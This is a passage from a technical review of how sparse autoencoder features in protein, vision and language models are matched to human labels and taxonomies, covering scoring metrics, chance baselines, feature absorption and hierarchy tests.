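Researchers can also work around missing labels by using properties that can be calculated for every residue. Setlur, Mihajlovic and Lee (2026), in *Interpreting Latent Protein Language Model Features with Geometric Annotations*, did this for SAEs on three layers of the same small ESM-2 model. They used AlphaFold's predicted structures and summarised the 21-residue window around each residue in 44 numbers. Most describe how the chain bends, twists and contacts other parts of the protein, and five describe its amino acids. For each feature, they trained a classifier made of many small decision trees to predict from these numbers where the feature fires.

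They also tested InterPro labels, short sequence motifs and position in the chain, such as "first ten residues". The table shows the percentage of features with a statistically significant link to each:

| Source of annotation | Layer 2 | Layer 4 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| InterPro, same residues | 42 | 61 | 68 |
| InterPro, same proteins | 56 | 57 | 57 |
| Position in the chain | 62 | 79 | 71 |
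| Sequence motif | 69 | 78 | 77 |
| Local geometry | 84 | 93 | 94 |
| Any of these | 87 | 94 | 95 |

Geometry covers the most features, but its test is also easier to pass because a classifier with 44 inputs can fit many patterns, whereas an InterPro label is a single yes or no for each residue. The test for InterPro labels on whole proteins is also harder to pass because random arrangements already have a median F1 of about 0.5, so a real match stands out less.

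Relying on AlphaFold could also be circular, because both it and ESM-2 learned from protein sequences. Setlur and colleagues repeated the analysis on seven proteins with experimentally determined structures, and no score changed by more than about 0.03.

Geometry can also reveal differences that recall by domain misses. Four features at layer 4 all match the InterPro label "Histidine kinase/HSP90-like ATPase domain", but each fires on a different part of the domain. Two fire on different sections of one group of helices, one on the stretch connecting it to the next group, and one on that next group. A database comparison alone would count them as four matches with one concept.

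Setlur and colleagues looked for such differences systematically by comparing the pattern of measurements each classifier relied on. They counted features as distinguishable if the cosine similarity between their patterns was below 0.5. At layer 4, features were distinguishable in 78 per cent of the cases where they shared an InterPro label. That figure is hard to interpret without a baseline. Because many of the measurements overlap, two classifiers trained on different samples for the same feature might also rely on different measurements, and the study does not report how often that happens.

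### Significant but weak

Testing 10,240 features at the usual level of p < 0.05 would produce about 512 false positives even if no feature had any link to geometry. Setlur and colleagues controlled for this with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false discoveries among the accepted results. It sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and finds the highest rank k for which:

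p ≤ 0.05 × k/m

Every result up to that rank counts as significant. At layer 4, about 9,500 features passed the geometry test, so the procedure allows for about 475 false discoveries among them. Because k was so close to m, the cut-off was 0.046, only slightly stricter than 0.05.

To compute p-values, the researchers randomly shuffled the positions where a feature fired within each protein 100 times, keeping the number of positions fixed. This null model has a weakness similar to the one with repeated words in BERT. Geometry and domain labels change gradually along the chain, and a feature often fires on a run of neighbouring residues, but shuffling residues one at a time breaks up these runs.

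Suppose a feature fires on a run of 20 residues in a chain of 300. If the whole run is moved to a random position, it falls entirely within the first third of the chain 29 per cent of the time. The chance is less than one in a billion if the 20 residues are scattered independently. Combining many proteins makes large accidental matches rarer, but shuffling residues independently still understates how much scores vary by chance. This may be one reason why 79 per cent of features at layer 4 had a significant link to something as simple as position. Moving whole runs would be a stricter test.

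A significant link can also be too weak to explain a feature. Setlur and colleagues measured strength with PR-AUC, the area under a classifier's precision-recall curve. Features fire on about 1 per cent of residues, so random guessing has a PR-AUC of about 0.01. A classifier that reaches 0.05 does much better than chance, but it is still usually wrong when it predicts that a feature fires.

Among features with a significant geometric link, only 5, 18 and 8 per cent at layers 2, 4 and 6 had a PR-AUC above 0.3 on new proteins. At layer 4, that is about 17 per cent of all features, compared with the 93 per cent in the table. The smaller number is a better estimate of how many features local geometry helps to explain.

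### Whether the model uses the features

Setlur and colleagues also removed some features to see whether ESM-2's predictions changed. ESM-2 does not output a full structure, but one can extract a map of which residues it predicts to be in contact. Feature 373 is linked to contacts between residues that are far apart along the chain. As the researchers reduced it in 11 steps, the geometry of the predicted contacts shifted steadily. The paper is inconsistent about contacts at intermediate distances, which became less likely according to the text but more likely according to a figure caption.

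The researchers then removed 200 features, one at a time, across 947 proteins. For many of these features, the relevant geometric property changed more than it did when they removed other features that fire about as often. They describe the experiment as preliminary, but it suggests that some of these features affect the model's output.

A good match does not guarantee such an effect. In Boltz-1, Jedryszek and colleagues found a direction that identified strands with an F1 of 0.78. Adding it to the activations did not produce more strands at any of the 13 layers they tested, although the same method worked for helices. They suspect that Boltz-1 builds strands from a separate representation of pairs of residues, which they did not change.

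### Labeled share and concept coverage

Most of CodeBERT's clusters matched a syntactic label, yet half of the labels had no matching cluster. Protein features also need two separate measures. The labeled share is the percentage of features that match some concept, and concept coverage is the percentage of concepts that have a matching feature. Coverage can also be high when the labeled share is low. If there are ten concepts, and ten out of 100 features each match a different one while the other 90 match none, the labeled share is 10 per cent and the coverage is 100 per cent.

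The two can move in opposite directions. In *RumiFold*, Lu, Bau and Jin (2026) trained a general-purpose language model to predict protein structures. The model takes its input from ESM-C, a newer protein language model, and stores information about each residue that it later uses to answer questions. They trained SAEs with 16,384 features on the ESM-C input and on this stored information, before and after teaching the model to predict protein functions. They gave a feature a Swiss-Prot label only if it predicted the concept on new proteins better than an untrained dictionary of the same size did.

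| SAE trained on | Features labeled | Domains and motifs covered (of 179) | Binding sites covered (of 141) | Active sites covered (of 69) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESM-C input | 21.3% | 37 | 17 | 7 |
| RumiFold, before function training | 13.6% | 50 | 32 | 13 |
| RumiFold, after function training | 13.7% | 64 | 35 | 19 |
| Untrained dictionary | 1.1% | – | – | – |

The untrained dictionary shows how many labels the rule assigns by chance, and 13.7 per cent is well above that baseline. The ESM-C input has the highest labeled share, but its features cover only 61 of the 389 concepts in the table (16 per cent), while RumiFold's cover 118 (30 per cent) after function training. Most of the labeled ESM-C features detect protein families, so many of them add to the labeled share without covering any of these sites or domains.

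Parsan and colleagues report results for two types of SAE on the larger ESM-2 model. Both types covered 233 of 476 concepts, although one had 216 more matching pairs than the other (2,677 versus 2,461).

The labeled share also depends on who supplies the labels. According to *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (2026), agents based on GPT-5 described all 16,384 features in an ESM-C dictionary. That makes the labeled share 100 per cent, but the descriptions are not a fixed list of concepts that a feature can fail to match.

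Concept coverage is also limited because it requires a single feature for each concept. In Boltz-1, the best single feature for strands had an F1 of 0.51, compared with 0.82 for a probe on the original activations. A probe that used all the SAE features together recovered about 97 per cent of the original probes' performance across concepts. A concept that no single feature covers may therefore still be spread over several features.

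## Bird and object attributes matched to single features

Because SAE features overlap, researchers search for the single feature that best matches each label. In a large dictionary, some feature will match well by chance, and a concept spread over several features may have no good match.

The approach is older than SAEs. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) applied it to single units of vision networks, using images labeled with more than 1,000 concepts, mostly pixel by pixel. They took the 0.5 per cent of image locations where a unit was most active and compared them with each concept's pixels. A unit counted as a detector if its IoU with a concept exceeded 0.04. This threshold is well above chance, since a unit active at random locations would average at most about 0.005. When they randomly rotated the activations of a 256-unit layer, which loses no information, 80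 per cent fewer concepts had a detector. Arbitrary directions would therefore not have matched the concepts as well as the units did.

### Labels that are too broad or too narrow

Many other scores are in use, and some favour the wrong label. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, give an example with six images: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. A unit fires on the dogs and the cat, so the right label is "pet".

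| Label | Precision | Recall | F1 | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.50 |

Precision is the same for "pet" and "animal", and recall is the same for "pet", "dog" and "cat". Only F1 and IoU single out the right label. (Oikarinen and colleagues use the names "precision" and "recall" the other way round, because they treat the label as a prediction of the unit's activity. The table keeps the definitions used for features so far.)

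A common way to check a label is to show people the images that activate a unit most and ask whether the label fits. This measures only precision, so the raters would accept "animal" for a unit that responds only to pets.

Oikarinen and colleagues turned the example into two tests. The missing-labels test removes about half of a concept's positive labels at random, which makes the concept too narrow. The extra-labels test adds positive labels to random inputs until the concept has about twice as many, which makes it too broad. If the original label was right, the score should fall in both tests. They tried 18 scores on simulated units and on real ones from vision and language models. To pass, a score had to fall by more than 0.001 for over 90 per cent of units.

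| Result | Examples |
|---|---|
| Passed both tests | correlation, cosine similarity, AUPRC, F1, IoU |
| Failed the extra-labels test | precision, AUC |
| Failed the missing-labels test | recall, difference in mean activation |
| Failed both tests | accuracy, Spearman's rank correlation |

(AUPRC is another name for PR-AUC.)

Most of the failures come from rare concepts. Suppose a unit matches a concept perfectly and both occur in one input out of 10,000. Doubling the number of positive labels adds one wrong label per 10,000 inputs, so accuracy falls only from 1 to 0.9999. F1, by contrast, falls to 0.67 no matter how rare the concept is. AUC works for units that fire on at least 1 per cent of inputs but fails at 0.1 per cent, and many SAE features fire that rarely.

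Test results also depend on how researchers choose the inputs. Correlation passes on a random sample, but fails the extra-labels test if half the sample consists of the inputs that activate the unit most strongly. Several studies that score written descriptions of features use this kind of mixed sample.

Random additions and deletions are a crude model of real categories, so the researchers repeated the tests with broader and narrower categories from WordNet. All five scores passed again, though F1 and IoU only just passed the missing-labels test, at 92 per cent. The researchers also took units whose meaning they already knew, such as the output units of image classifiers, and checked whether each score ranked the right labels above the wrong ones. Correlation did best, at 0.88 out of 1. Cosine similarity scored 0.87, and F1 and IoU scored 0.81. But adding 1 to every activation of one set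 of units, which doesn't change what they respond to, cut the cosine similarity result from about 0.9 or higher to below 0.05.

The missing-labels test also has an awkward consequence. F1 passes it for the same reason that it undervalued protein features with incomplete annotations.

### One feature or several for each attribute

Klotz and colleagues use F1 to match SAE features with image labels. One dataset has bird photographs labeled with 312 attributes, such as bill shape and belly pattern, and the other, COCO, has everyday scenes labeled with 80 kinds of object. They train SAEs with 128 to 4,096 features on the final-layer activations of two vision models, CLIP and DINOv2. CLIP was trained on images paired with captions, and DINOv2 on images alone. Each image has one activation, so a feature fires on the whole image or not at all.

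In one-to-one matching, each attribute gets the feature with the highest F1 for that attribute, so several attributes can share a feature. For example, "yellow head", "yellow crown" and "yellow throat" might all get a general feature for yellow.

One-to-one matching undervalues an attribute that the SAE has split among several features. Klotz and colleagues therefore devised a many-to-one method, Fully-Binary Matching Pursuit, which builds a group of features for each attribute:

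1. Score every feature against the attribute's images that the group does not yet cover, and pick the best.
2. Treat the group as firing on an image if any of its features does (a logical OR).
3. If the new feature does not raise the group's F1 against the full label, leave it out and stop.
4. Otherwise keep it, remove the images it covers from the remaining target, and repeat until the group reaches a size limit.

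Suppose there are ten photographs, and the birds in images 1 to 6 have a striped belly. With F1 as the score in each round, four features compare as follows:

| Feature | Fires on images | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3 | **0.67** | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1, 2, 3, 8 | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 4, 5, 7 | 0.44 | **0.67** | 0 |
| D | 6, 8, 9, 10 | 0.20 | 0.29 | **0.40** |

The method picks A in the first round, which leaves images 4, 5 and 6 to cover. B now adds nothing, because it covers the same striped birds as A. The method picks C in the second round, which raises the group's F1 from 0.67 to 0.83. Only image 6 remains. D is the best feature for it, but adding D would also bring in three wrong images and lower the F1 to 0.75, so the method stops with A and C.

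Taking the two features with the highest individual scores would have given A and B, whose joint F1 of 0.60 is lower than A's alone. This simple method also scored lower than the new one on real data. For one type of SAE with 2,048 features trained on COCO, groups of up to ten features scored 0.16 with the simple method and 0.40 with the new one, after subtracting a baseline.

A logical OR can add images to a group but never remove any, so a wrong image stays for good, whereas a later feature can supply a missing one. Klotz and colleagues therefore recommend choosing features by a version of F1 that favours precision. With P for precision and R for recall:

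F_β = (1 + β²) × P × R/(β² × P + R)

Their default is β = 0.5 with at most three features per group. The group as a whole is still scored with ordinary F1. (The paper's formula for the final score prints a logical AND, but the algorithm uses OR.)

Combining features with OR limits what the method can repair. OR works if the SAE has separate features for striped bellies on sparrows and on woodpeckers. In Klotz and colleagues' example, however, one feature represents stripes and another represents bellies. An OR of those two would fire on any bird with stripes anywhere or a visible belly, so picking out striped bellies would require an AND.

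Many-to-one matching still scored higher than one-to-one matching for every type of SAE. For the bird attributes, both scored well below a linear probe, so the activations contain information about these attributes that no small group of features captures.

Oikarinen and colleagues found that scores based on activation strength did somewhat better than scores based only on whether a unit is active, but Klotz and colleagues found the reverse for SAEs. When they switched to a method that uses activation strength, matching was competitive on COCO at small and moderate sizes but barely better than an untrained SAE on birds. Both findings can hold because a classifier's output unit is active to some degree on every image, so any cut-off discards information, whereas an SAE feature is already zero on most images.

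### Why bigger dictionaries match better by luck

A search over more features finds a better best match even if none of them means anything. Suppose 10 out of 1,000 images show a bird with a purple belly, and each feature fires on 10 images at random. F1 is then the number of shared images divided by 10. These are the results for independent features:

| Features searched | Average best F1 | Best F1 that chance exceeds at most 5% of the time |
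|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| 128 | 0.14 | 0.2 |
| 1,024 | 0.21 | 0.3 |
| 4,096 | 0.23 | 0.3 |
| 131,072 | 0.31 | 0.4 |

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, analyse the same effect in comparisons between two models, where researchers often report the most similar pair of layers. They derive an upper limit on the inflation. This limit grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so it keeps rising, but more and more slowly. Similar layers or features count as fewer comparisons than their number suggests, but the inflation remains.

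The remedy is the same as when choosing the best number of clusters, which is to repeat the whole search on shuffled labels and compare the best scores. In each shuffle, every feature must face the same labels, which preserves the overlaps between features. If τ is the score that chance exceeds at most 5 per cent of the time, Gröger and colleagues rescale the observed maximum T as:

calibrated score = (T − τ)/(1 − τ), or 0 if T is below τ

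In the purple-belly example, a best F1 of 0.5 becomes 0.38 with 128 features, 0.29 with 4,096 and 0.17 with 131,072.

Finding the best feature first and shuffling the labels only for that one saves time but can produce false positives. *Beyond Participant-Level Cross-Validation* (2026) tested this shortcut for choosing between predictive models on data with no real effect. With eight candidates, the shortcut gave a significant result 24 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent when the whole search was repeated for each shuffle.

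*Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) measured how much each SAE feature's average activation differed between two groups of inputs, then compared the largest difference with the largest from each of 200 shuffles. The real maximum was 31.55, while the shuffled maximums averaged 1.43 and never reached the real value. Chance therefore does not explain a match this strong, even in a search over many features.

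Another option is to choose the feature on some of the data and score it on the rest, where a match that was only luck should disappear. InterPLM did this with proteins. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) did it when searching 1,089 locations in a language model for information about demographic identity, choosing the best location using three question templates and scoring it on a fourth.

Klotz and colleagues instead subtracted the score of an untrained SAE of the same size, matched in the same way. The untrained score rose steadily as the SAE grew from 128 to 4,096 features, for both datasets and both vision models, which confirms that size alone inflates the matching score.

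An untrained SAE applies random directions to real CLIP activations, and a random direction can pick up real information, such as a rough difference between seabirds and songbirds. Subtracting the untrained SAE's score removes the effect of that information as well as luck, so this baseline is stricter than shuffled labels in one respect. But the subtraction doesn't rescale the result, so the highest possible score falls as the dictionary grows and the untrained SAE scores higher. A perfect match scores 0.8 if the untrained SAE scores 0.2, but 0.7 if it scores 0.3. This could explain part of any decline at large dictionary sizes.

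Counting matches above a high threshold is less sensitive to size. When Bau and colleagues widened a layer from 256 to 768 units, more concepts had a detector, but widening it further to 1,024 or 2,048 brought no significant increase.

### Trained, untrained and random features

Klotz and colleagues also tested the measures themselves by comparing their values for trained SAEs, the untrained SAE and random activations. A useful measure should be clearly highest for the trained SAEs.

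| Measure | What it assesses | Result |
|---|---|---|
| CKNNA | whether images that were close together stay close | higher for the untrained SAE than for trained ones |
| Monosemanticity score (MS) | how similar the images that activate a feature are | hardly differed on either dataset |
| Feature monosemanticity score (FMS) | how well a predictor links features to labels | hardly differed on birds, but did on COCO |
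| Matching F1 | agreement with labels, one-to-one or many-to-one | clearly highest for trained SAEs |
| TAPAScore | response to a changed attribute | near zero without training |

The CKNNA result makes sense because random projections tend to preserve distances. MS and FMS were designed for individual features, but the researchers averaged them over a whole SAE, so this may not be a fair test of them.

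An untrained SAE is a weak baseline, however. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built stronger ones by training SAEs on language models while keeping parts of each SAE random. In one version, they fixed the encoder at random values, so the SAE could learn only each feature's firing threshold and how to reconstruct the activation. They then used the single most useful feature to identify concepts such as sentiment or a person's profession. For one type of SAE with 73,728 features, accuracy was 0.70 with full training and 0.65 with the random encoder, compared with 0.50 for guessing.

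Korznikov and colleagues conclude that a large dictionary can inflate such scores, since some of its many features will fit a concept by chance. If they measured accuracy on new examples, as is usual, chance is unlikely to explain all of the 0.65, so the random directions probably also picked up real information. Either way, training the encoder added only 0.05. Klotz and colleagues did not compare their matching scores with those of partly random SAEs, so it is unclear how much of their advantage would survive that comparison.

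One can also randomise the model instead of the SAE. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) found that SAEs can score about as well on transformers with random weights as on trained ones when a language model describes the features. Matching features to an expert database separated the two cases much better for proteins, where no feature from the shuffled ESM-2 matched a biological concept.

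### Changing one attribute at a time

A feature can match "sports ball" because it responds to tennis. In a TopK SAE with 2,048 features, the four images that most strongly activated the feature matched to "sports ball" all showed tennis scenes, but one had no "sports ball" label and no visible ball. No correction for chance would detect this error, because tennis and balls really do occur together.

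To separate such cases, Klotz and colleagues used an image generator to make pairs of images meant to differ in one attribute. In 2,933 pairs of bird images, one attribute replaced another, such as a spotted breast in place of a plain one, while the bird, pose and background stayed the same. In 2,534 pairs of COCO scenes, one kind of object was missing from one of the two images.

For each pair, they checked whether the group of features matched to an attribute was active, meaning that at least one of them fired:

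d = (1 if the group is active after the edit, otherwise 0) − (1 if it was active before, otherwise 0)

The targeted attribute perturbation alignment score, or TAPAScore, averages d over all pairs for the added attribute and subtracts the average for the removed one:

TAPAScore = average d(added) − average d(removed)

Suppose four plain-breasted birds become spotted. The "spotted" group switches on in three of the four pairs, and the "plain" group switches off in two. The score is 0.75 − (−0.5) = 1.25. The maximum is 2 for birds but only 1 for COCO, where nothing is added, so scores can't be compared across the two datasets. A group that is active on every image scores 0, even if its recall is high.

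For the SAEs trained on CLIP, better matching did not always bring a better response:

| Type of SAE | Matching, birds | TAPAScore, birds | TAPAScore, COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | rises up to 2,048 features | peaks early, then falls sharply | falls at large sizes |
| BatchTopK | peaks at 512 | follows matching | falls at large sizes |
| Matryoshka | peaks at 256 | follows matching | rises up to 2,048, then levels off |
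| JumpReLU | dips at 256, then rises up to 4,096 | roughly stable | falls at 4,096 |

(The four types differ mainly in how they limit the number of active features. Matryoshka SAEs also nest smaller dictionaries inside larger ones. The table describes many-to-one matching.)

On COCO, matching improved with size for all four types before levelling off, while TAPAScore eventually declined for three of them. Across all the SAEs, the two measures were positively correlated on birds. On COCO, TAPAScore was almost unrelated to many-to-one matching and negatively correlated with one-to-one matching. Choosing a COCO dictionary by its one-to-one matching score would therefore tend to favour one that responds worse to the actual change.

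One possible explanation is that larger dictionaries contain more features for narrow contexts. A feature for one bird species matches that species' breast pattern very well, but the edit changes the pattern without changing the species, so the feature doesn't respond. The study did not test this directly.

Klotz and colleagues recommend moderate dictionary sizes, but the evidence for this recommendation is weaker with DINOv2, where the decline on COCO was mild and Matryoshka SAEs had their highest TAPAScore on birds at the largest sizes.

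Klotz and colleagues also checked groups matched to attributes that the edit should have left alone. These groups switched on or off in 12 per cent of cases on COCO and 21 per cent on birds, rates the researchers consider low. Switches in random directions would cancel out in TAPAScore rather than inflate it, but 21 per cent is still a lot for edits that should change a single attribute.

### Faulty edits and faulty labels

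Some of those switches may come from the editing. A good feature looks unresponsive when an edit fails, and a bad one can look responsive if the edit also changes something else. To find failed edits, the researchers trained a classifier on the original images and inspected the pairs it got wrong. In a blind check of bird pairs that the classifier had passed, people rejected 10.7 per cent, so roughly one in ten of these pairs may be faulty. On COCO, people reviewed all 2,504 pairs that the classifier had passed and rejected 36 per cent, mostly because part of the object remained. The final COCO set contains only the pairs they approved.

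The bird labels also contain errors. Three of the four images that most strongly activated the group for "orange upperparts" lacked that label because the orange was on the birds' underparts. The features responded to the colour but not its position. One of the top images for "striped breast" clearly showed stripes but had the wrong label. Mistakes like these affect TAPAScore as well as matching, because the score tests features chosen using the labels. Rare attributes are a separate problem. None of the top four images for "purple underparts" showed them, probably because the SAE had seen too few examples to learn a feature for the attribute.

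### Responding to an image and affecting the output

Klotz and colleagues describe TAPAScore as a test of causal alignment. It shows that changing the image changes the feature, but not that the feature affects anything in the model. A feature could respond correctly to every added stripe while the model's answers depended on something else. Oikarinen and colleagues distinguish explaining what activates a unit from explaining how it affects the output, and note that the two may need different methods.

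Answering the second question requires changing the feature itself. The SAEs in this study take their input from the final layer of each vision model, so little computation remains for their features to influence. Klotz and colleagues suggest altering the matched features and checking whether the output of a separate attribute classifier changes.

Random baselines matter for such experiments too. Korznikov and colleagues replaced some of the feature values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo" and checked whether the language model then placed Paris in Japan while still saying that people there speak French. The fully trained SAEs scored 0.72 to 0.74 at most settings. SAEs with fixed random decoder directions scored 0.57 to 0.62, which is most of the trained SAEs' score. SAEs whose decoder directions could turn at most 37 degrees from a random start scored up to 0.78, but that limit leaves room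 for a good deal of learning, so their dictionaries were not random.

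## Feature hierarchies and human taxonomies

The bird attributes formed a flat list, but a taxonomy also specifies how its categories nest. To match a taxonomy, an SAE needs a feature for each category, and a general category's feature must fire wherever the feature for one of its subcategories does. Scoring each level separately, as with the emotion labels, can miss cases where the general feature fails to fire.

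Suppose an SAE has a perfect bird feature and an animal feature that never fires when the bird feature does. Of the twelve words from before, the animal feature fires only on trout, salmon, cod and tuna. Its recall for "animal" is 0.5 and its F1 is 0.67, but its F1 for "fish" is 1. If we compared the features with only the lower level of the taxonomy, we would find perfect bird and fish features, although no feature covers animals in general.

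### First letters and absorption

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) showed in *A is for Absorption* that real SAEs fail in this way. Their labels were the first letters of words, which nobody can dispute. They prompted the language model Gemma 2 2B for the first letter of a word and recorded the activation at that word. They trained a linear probe for each letter, then looked for the SAE feature whose encoder direction was most similar to the probe's. The SAEs had about 16,000 or 65,000 features.

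No SAE matched the probes' F1. In SAEs with few active features per token, the letter features tended to have high precision and low recall. SAEs with many active features had the opposite problem.

One feature had an F1 of 0.81 for "starts with S" but did not fire on the word "short". A feature specific to "short" had absorbed the general one and fired instead. Its direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the S probe, about a fifth of the main feature's, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount of "starts with S". Switching it off reduced the model's preference for the letter S far more than switching off any other feature. After the researchers removed the S component from the "short" feature's direction, switching the feature off had no significant effect.

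The sparsity penalty explains why this happens. Let s be the direction for "starts with S" and w the direction for "short", both of length 1 and at right angles. The activation for "short" is s + w. Let δ be the degree of absorption, from 0 to 1. On "short", the S feature fires with strength 1 − δ, and the word feature fires with strength 1 and has the direction w + δs. The reconstruction is:

(1 − δ)s + (w + δs) = s + w

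This is exact for every δ, so absorption costs nothing in accuracy. The average penalty, however, is:

penalty = Pr(both) × (2 − δ) + Pr(S only)

In the artificial data, the general feature was present 25 per cent of the time and the specific feature 5 per cent. When the specific feature occurred only with the general one, full absorption would lower the penalty from 0.30 to 0.25. The trained SAE absorbed the general feature in this case, but recovered both features correctly when they occurred independently. Absorption also appeared in an SAE that limits the number of active features instead of penalising their total strength.

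The S feature in this example never fires wrongly, but it misses 5 of every 25 occurrences, so its recall is 0.80 and its F1 is 0.89. If specific features absorbed half of the occurrences, recall would fall to 0.50 and F1 to 0.67. Many-to-one matching can recover some of the loss, because adding the "short" feature to the S group does not lower precision. But if each group is limited to three features, the S group can cover only two such exceptions.

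To measure absorption, Chanin and colleagues looked for words that the probe classified correctly but on which all the main features for that letter were silent. They counted a word as absorbed if one other feature pointed slightly in the probe's direction and had a clearly larger effect on the answer than any other:

absorption rate = absorbed words/words the probe classifies correctly

Absorption occurred in every SAE tested, including ones trained on Llama and Qwen models. The rate rose with dictionary size and with sparsity, and it varied widely between letters. The measured rate is probably an underestimate, because it excludes cases where several features share the absorption or the main feature still fires weakly.

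The problem can also not show up in F1 if the feature fires weakly. When the researchers slightly varied the general feature's strength in the artificial data, its SAE feature fired at 0.22 instead of 1.00 if the specific feature was present. A cut-off at zero would count that as a full detection.

### Splitting and dictionary size

A general feature can also disappear through feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary divides it into narrower features. One SAE had separate features for words starting with "l" and "L". Adding the second feature to a classifier raised its F1 by about 0.08, while each further feature added less than 0.01. Splitting lowers one-to-one matching scores, but the two features together still cover the letter without arbitrary gaps.

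In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether a large enough dictionary would settle on a definitive set of features. They moved features from larger SAEs into smaller ones. A feature carried new information if it improved the smaller SAE's reconstruction, but if it made the reconstruction worse, it mostly duplicated similar features already there and could replace them.

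Testing every combination would have taken too long, so they used the similarity of the features' directions to predict which case applied. Of the 1,536 features in one SAE for GPT-2 Small, 657 had no close counterpart in an SAE with 768 features. One of these 657 fired on "make sure". The smaller SAE's reconstruction error exceeded the larger one's by 0.77 on text where this feature fired and by 0.48 elsewhere. The smaller SAE therefore did not capture some information at all.

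Larger dictionaries also combine features. An SAE can represent three colours and three shapes with six features, two of which fire on a blue square. With nine, it can have one feature for each combination, so only one has to fire. The sparsity penalty favours the nine features, even though they contain no new information.

To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the directions of 49,152 features from the first, which represented each one as a sum of about four of its own 2,304 features. The parts of the Albert Einstein feature, for example, included scientists, famous people, German and words starting with a capital E. A language model given descriptions of a feature's parts picked the right feature from five options 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent by guessing. But the parts explained only 55 per cent of the variance in the directions,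 which means that many features are not just sums of simpler ones.

They concluded that dictionary size sets the level of detail and that no single size is correct, although they studied only two language models and no very large SAEs. A good match with one level of a taxonomy may therefore reflect the chosen size. Reporting scores over a range of dictionary sizes helps, as it does with the number of clusters. Even then, the larger dictionary may not simply subdivide the features of the smaller one, because "blue square" belongs under both "blue" and "square".

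### Building a hierarchy into the SAE

Another option is to build two levels of features into the SAE. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (Muchane, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) describes the H-SAE, in which each general feature has its own small SAE of specific features. A specific feature can fire only if its parent does, and at most one fires per parent. Trained on Gemma 2 2B's activations for Wikipedia articles, the H-SAE learned a marriage feature with separate child features for divorce and engagement.

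It showed less absorption than an ordinary SAE on the first-letter task. It also used more similar features for translations of the same sentence. Of the 16 strongest features, eight each for English and French, an average of 8.4 appeared in only one language, compared with 9.8 for the ordinary SAE. Neither test measures whether the child features are more specific than their parents.

### Seven requirements for a hierarchy

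In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) proposed a broader set of tests for SAEs trained on images. Here a(p) and a(c) are the strengths of a parent feature and its child, and M is the average similarity between pairs of images, weighted by how strongly the feature fires on both.

| Requirement | Score |
|---|---|
| Features are coherent | M |
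| Parents are more abstract | 1 if M(p) < M(c), otherwise 0 |
| Siblings are similar | average cosine similarity between the siblings' typical images |
| An active child implies an active parent | Pr(a(p) > 0, given a(c) > 0) |
| The parent is at least as strong | Pr(a(p) ≥ a(c), given that both are active) |
| An active parent usually has an active child | Pr(at least one child is active, given a(p) > 0) |
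| Their strengths rise together | rank correlation of a(p) with the strongest child, where any child is active |

Suppose a bird feature has a single child, an owl feature, and they fire on five images as follows:

| Image | Bird | Owl |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 0.7 | 0 |

The bird feature is active on three of the four owl images, so the implication score is 0.75. It is at least as strong as the owl feature on two of the three images where both are active, a score of 0.67. The owl feature is active on three of the four images where the bird feature is active, a score of 0.75. But the correlation is −1, because the bird feature weakens steadily as the owl feature strengthens. Grandien and colleagues call this soft absorption. It resembles the weak firing in the first-letter study's artificial data, and a comparison that only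 distinguished active from inactive features would detect it only in image 4.

Comparing the strengths of features can also be unreliable if the SAE doesn't fix the length of its directions. Doubling a feature's values and halving the length of its direction leaves the reconstruction unchanged but can change which feature is stronger. Rescaling the parent doesn't affect the rank correlation, but if there are several children, rescaling one can change which is strongest on an image, and so change the correlation.

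Most SAEs do not come with a hierarchy, so the researchers built one from 500,000 captioned web images. They drew a link from parent to child if the parent was active for at least 90 per cent of the child's total activation. They then removed very small groups, features with a very large number of children, and redundant links. They scored the result on another 500,000 images. These are the results for six types of SAE trained on CLIP, averaged over three runs:

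| Type of SAE | Features in hierarchy | Greatest depth | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 2,120 | 3.7 | abstract parents and similar siblings, but inconsistent strengths |
| EWG (groups with different sparsity penalties) | 974 | 2.7 | no better than TopK |
| Matryoshka, nested dictionaries | 1,012 | 3.0 | parents about as likely to be more abstract as by chance |
| Matryoshka, nested sparsity limits | 3,341 | 5.7 | children often active with their parents |
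| H-SAE | 6,137 | 2.0 | parents almost never more abstract than their children |
| Matching pursuit | 0 | – | no hierarchy found |

The trends were similar for DINOv2 and for image patches in Gemma 4. In every type with a hierarchy, the correlation between parents and children was positive on average but negative for many individual parents.

The SAE with nested sparsity limits produced the only deep hierarchy, with 1,147 features at the third level or below. Some of that depth may be repetition, because about 1,700 of the SAE's features had an IoU above 0.5 with a sibling, so they fired on largely the same images. Parents were clearly more abstract than children only between the top two levels.

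The H-SAE result seems to conflict with the marriage example. Many of the H-SAE's child features responded to images with nothing obvious in common, so they were less coherent than their parents. But this version took images instead of text as input and had only 361 parent features, compared with many thousands in the language experiments, so the failure may not apply to the original.

The implication score is also weak evidence about the other SAEs, because the 90 per cent rule already guarantees a high value. If a bird feature never fires with the owl feature that absorbed it, the two are not linked and the evaluation leaves them out. When the researchers built the hierarchies with a different similarity measure, the implication score fell substantially.

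### Evaluation without a human taxonomy

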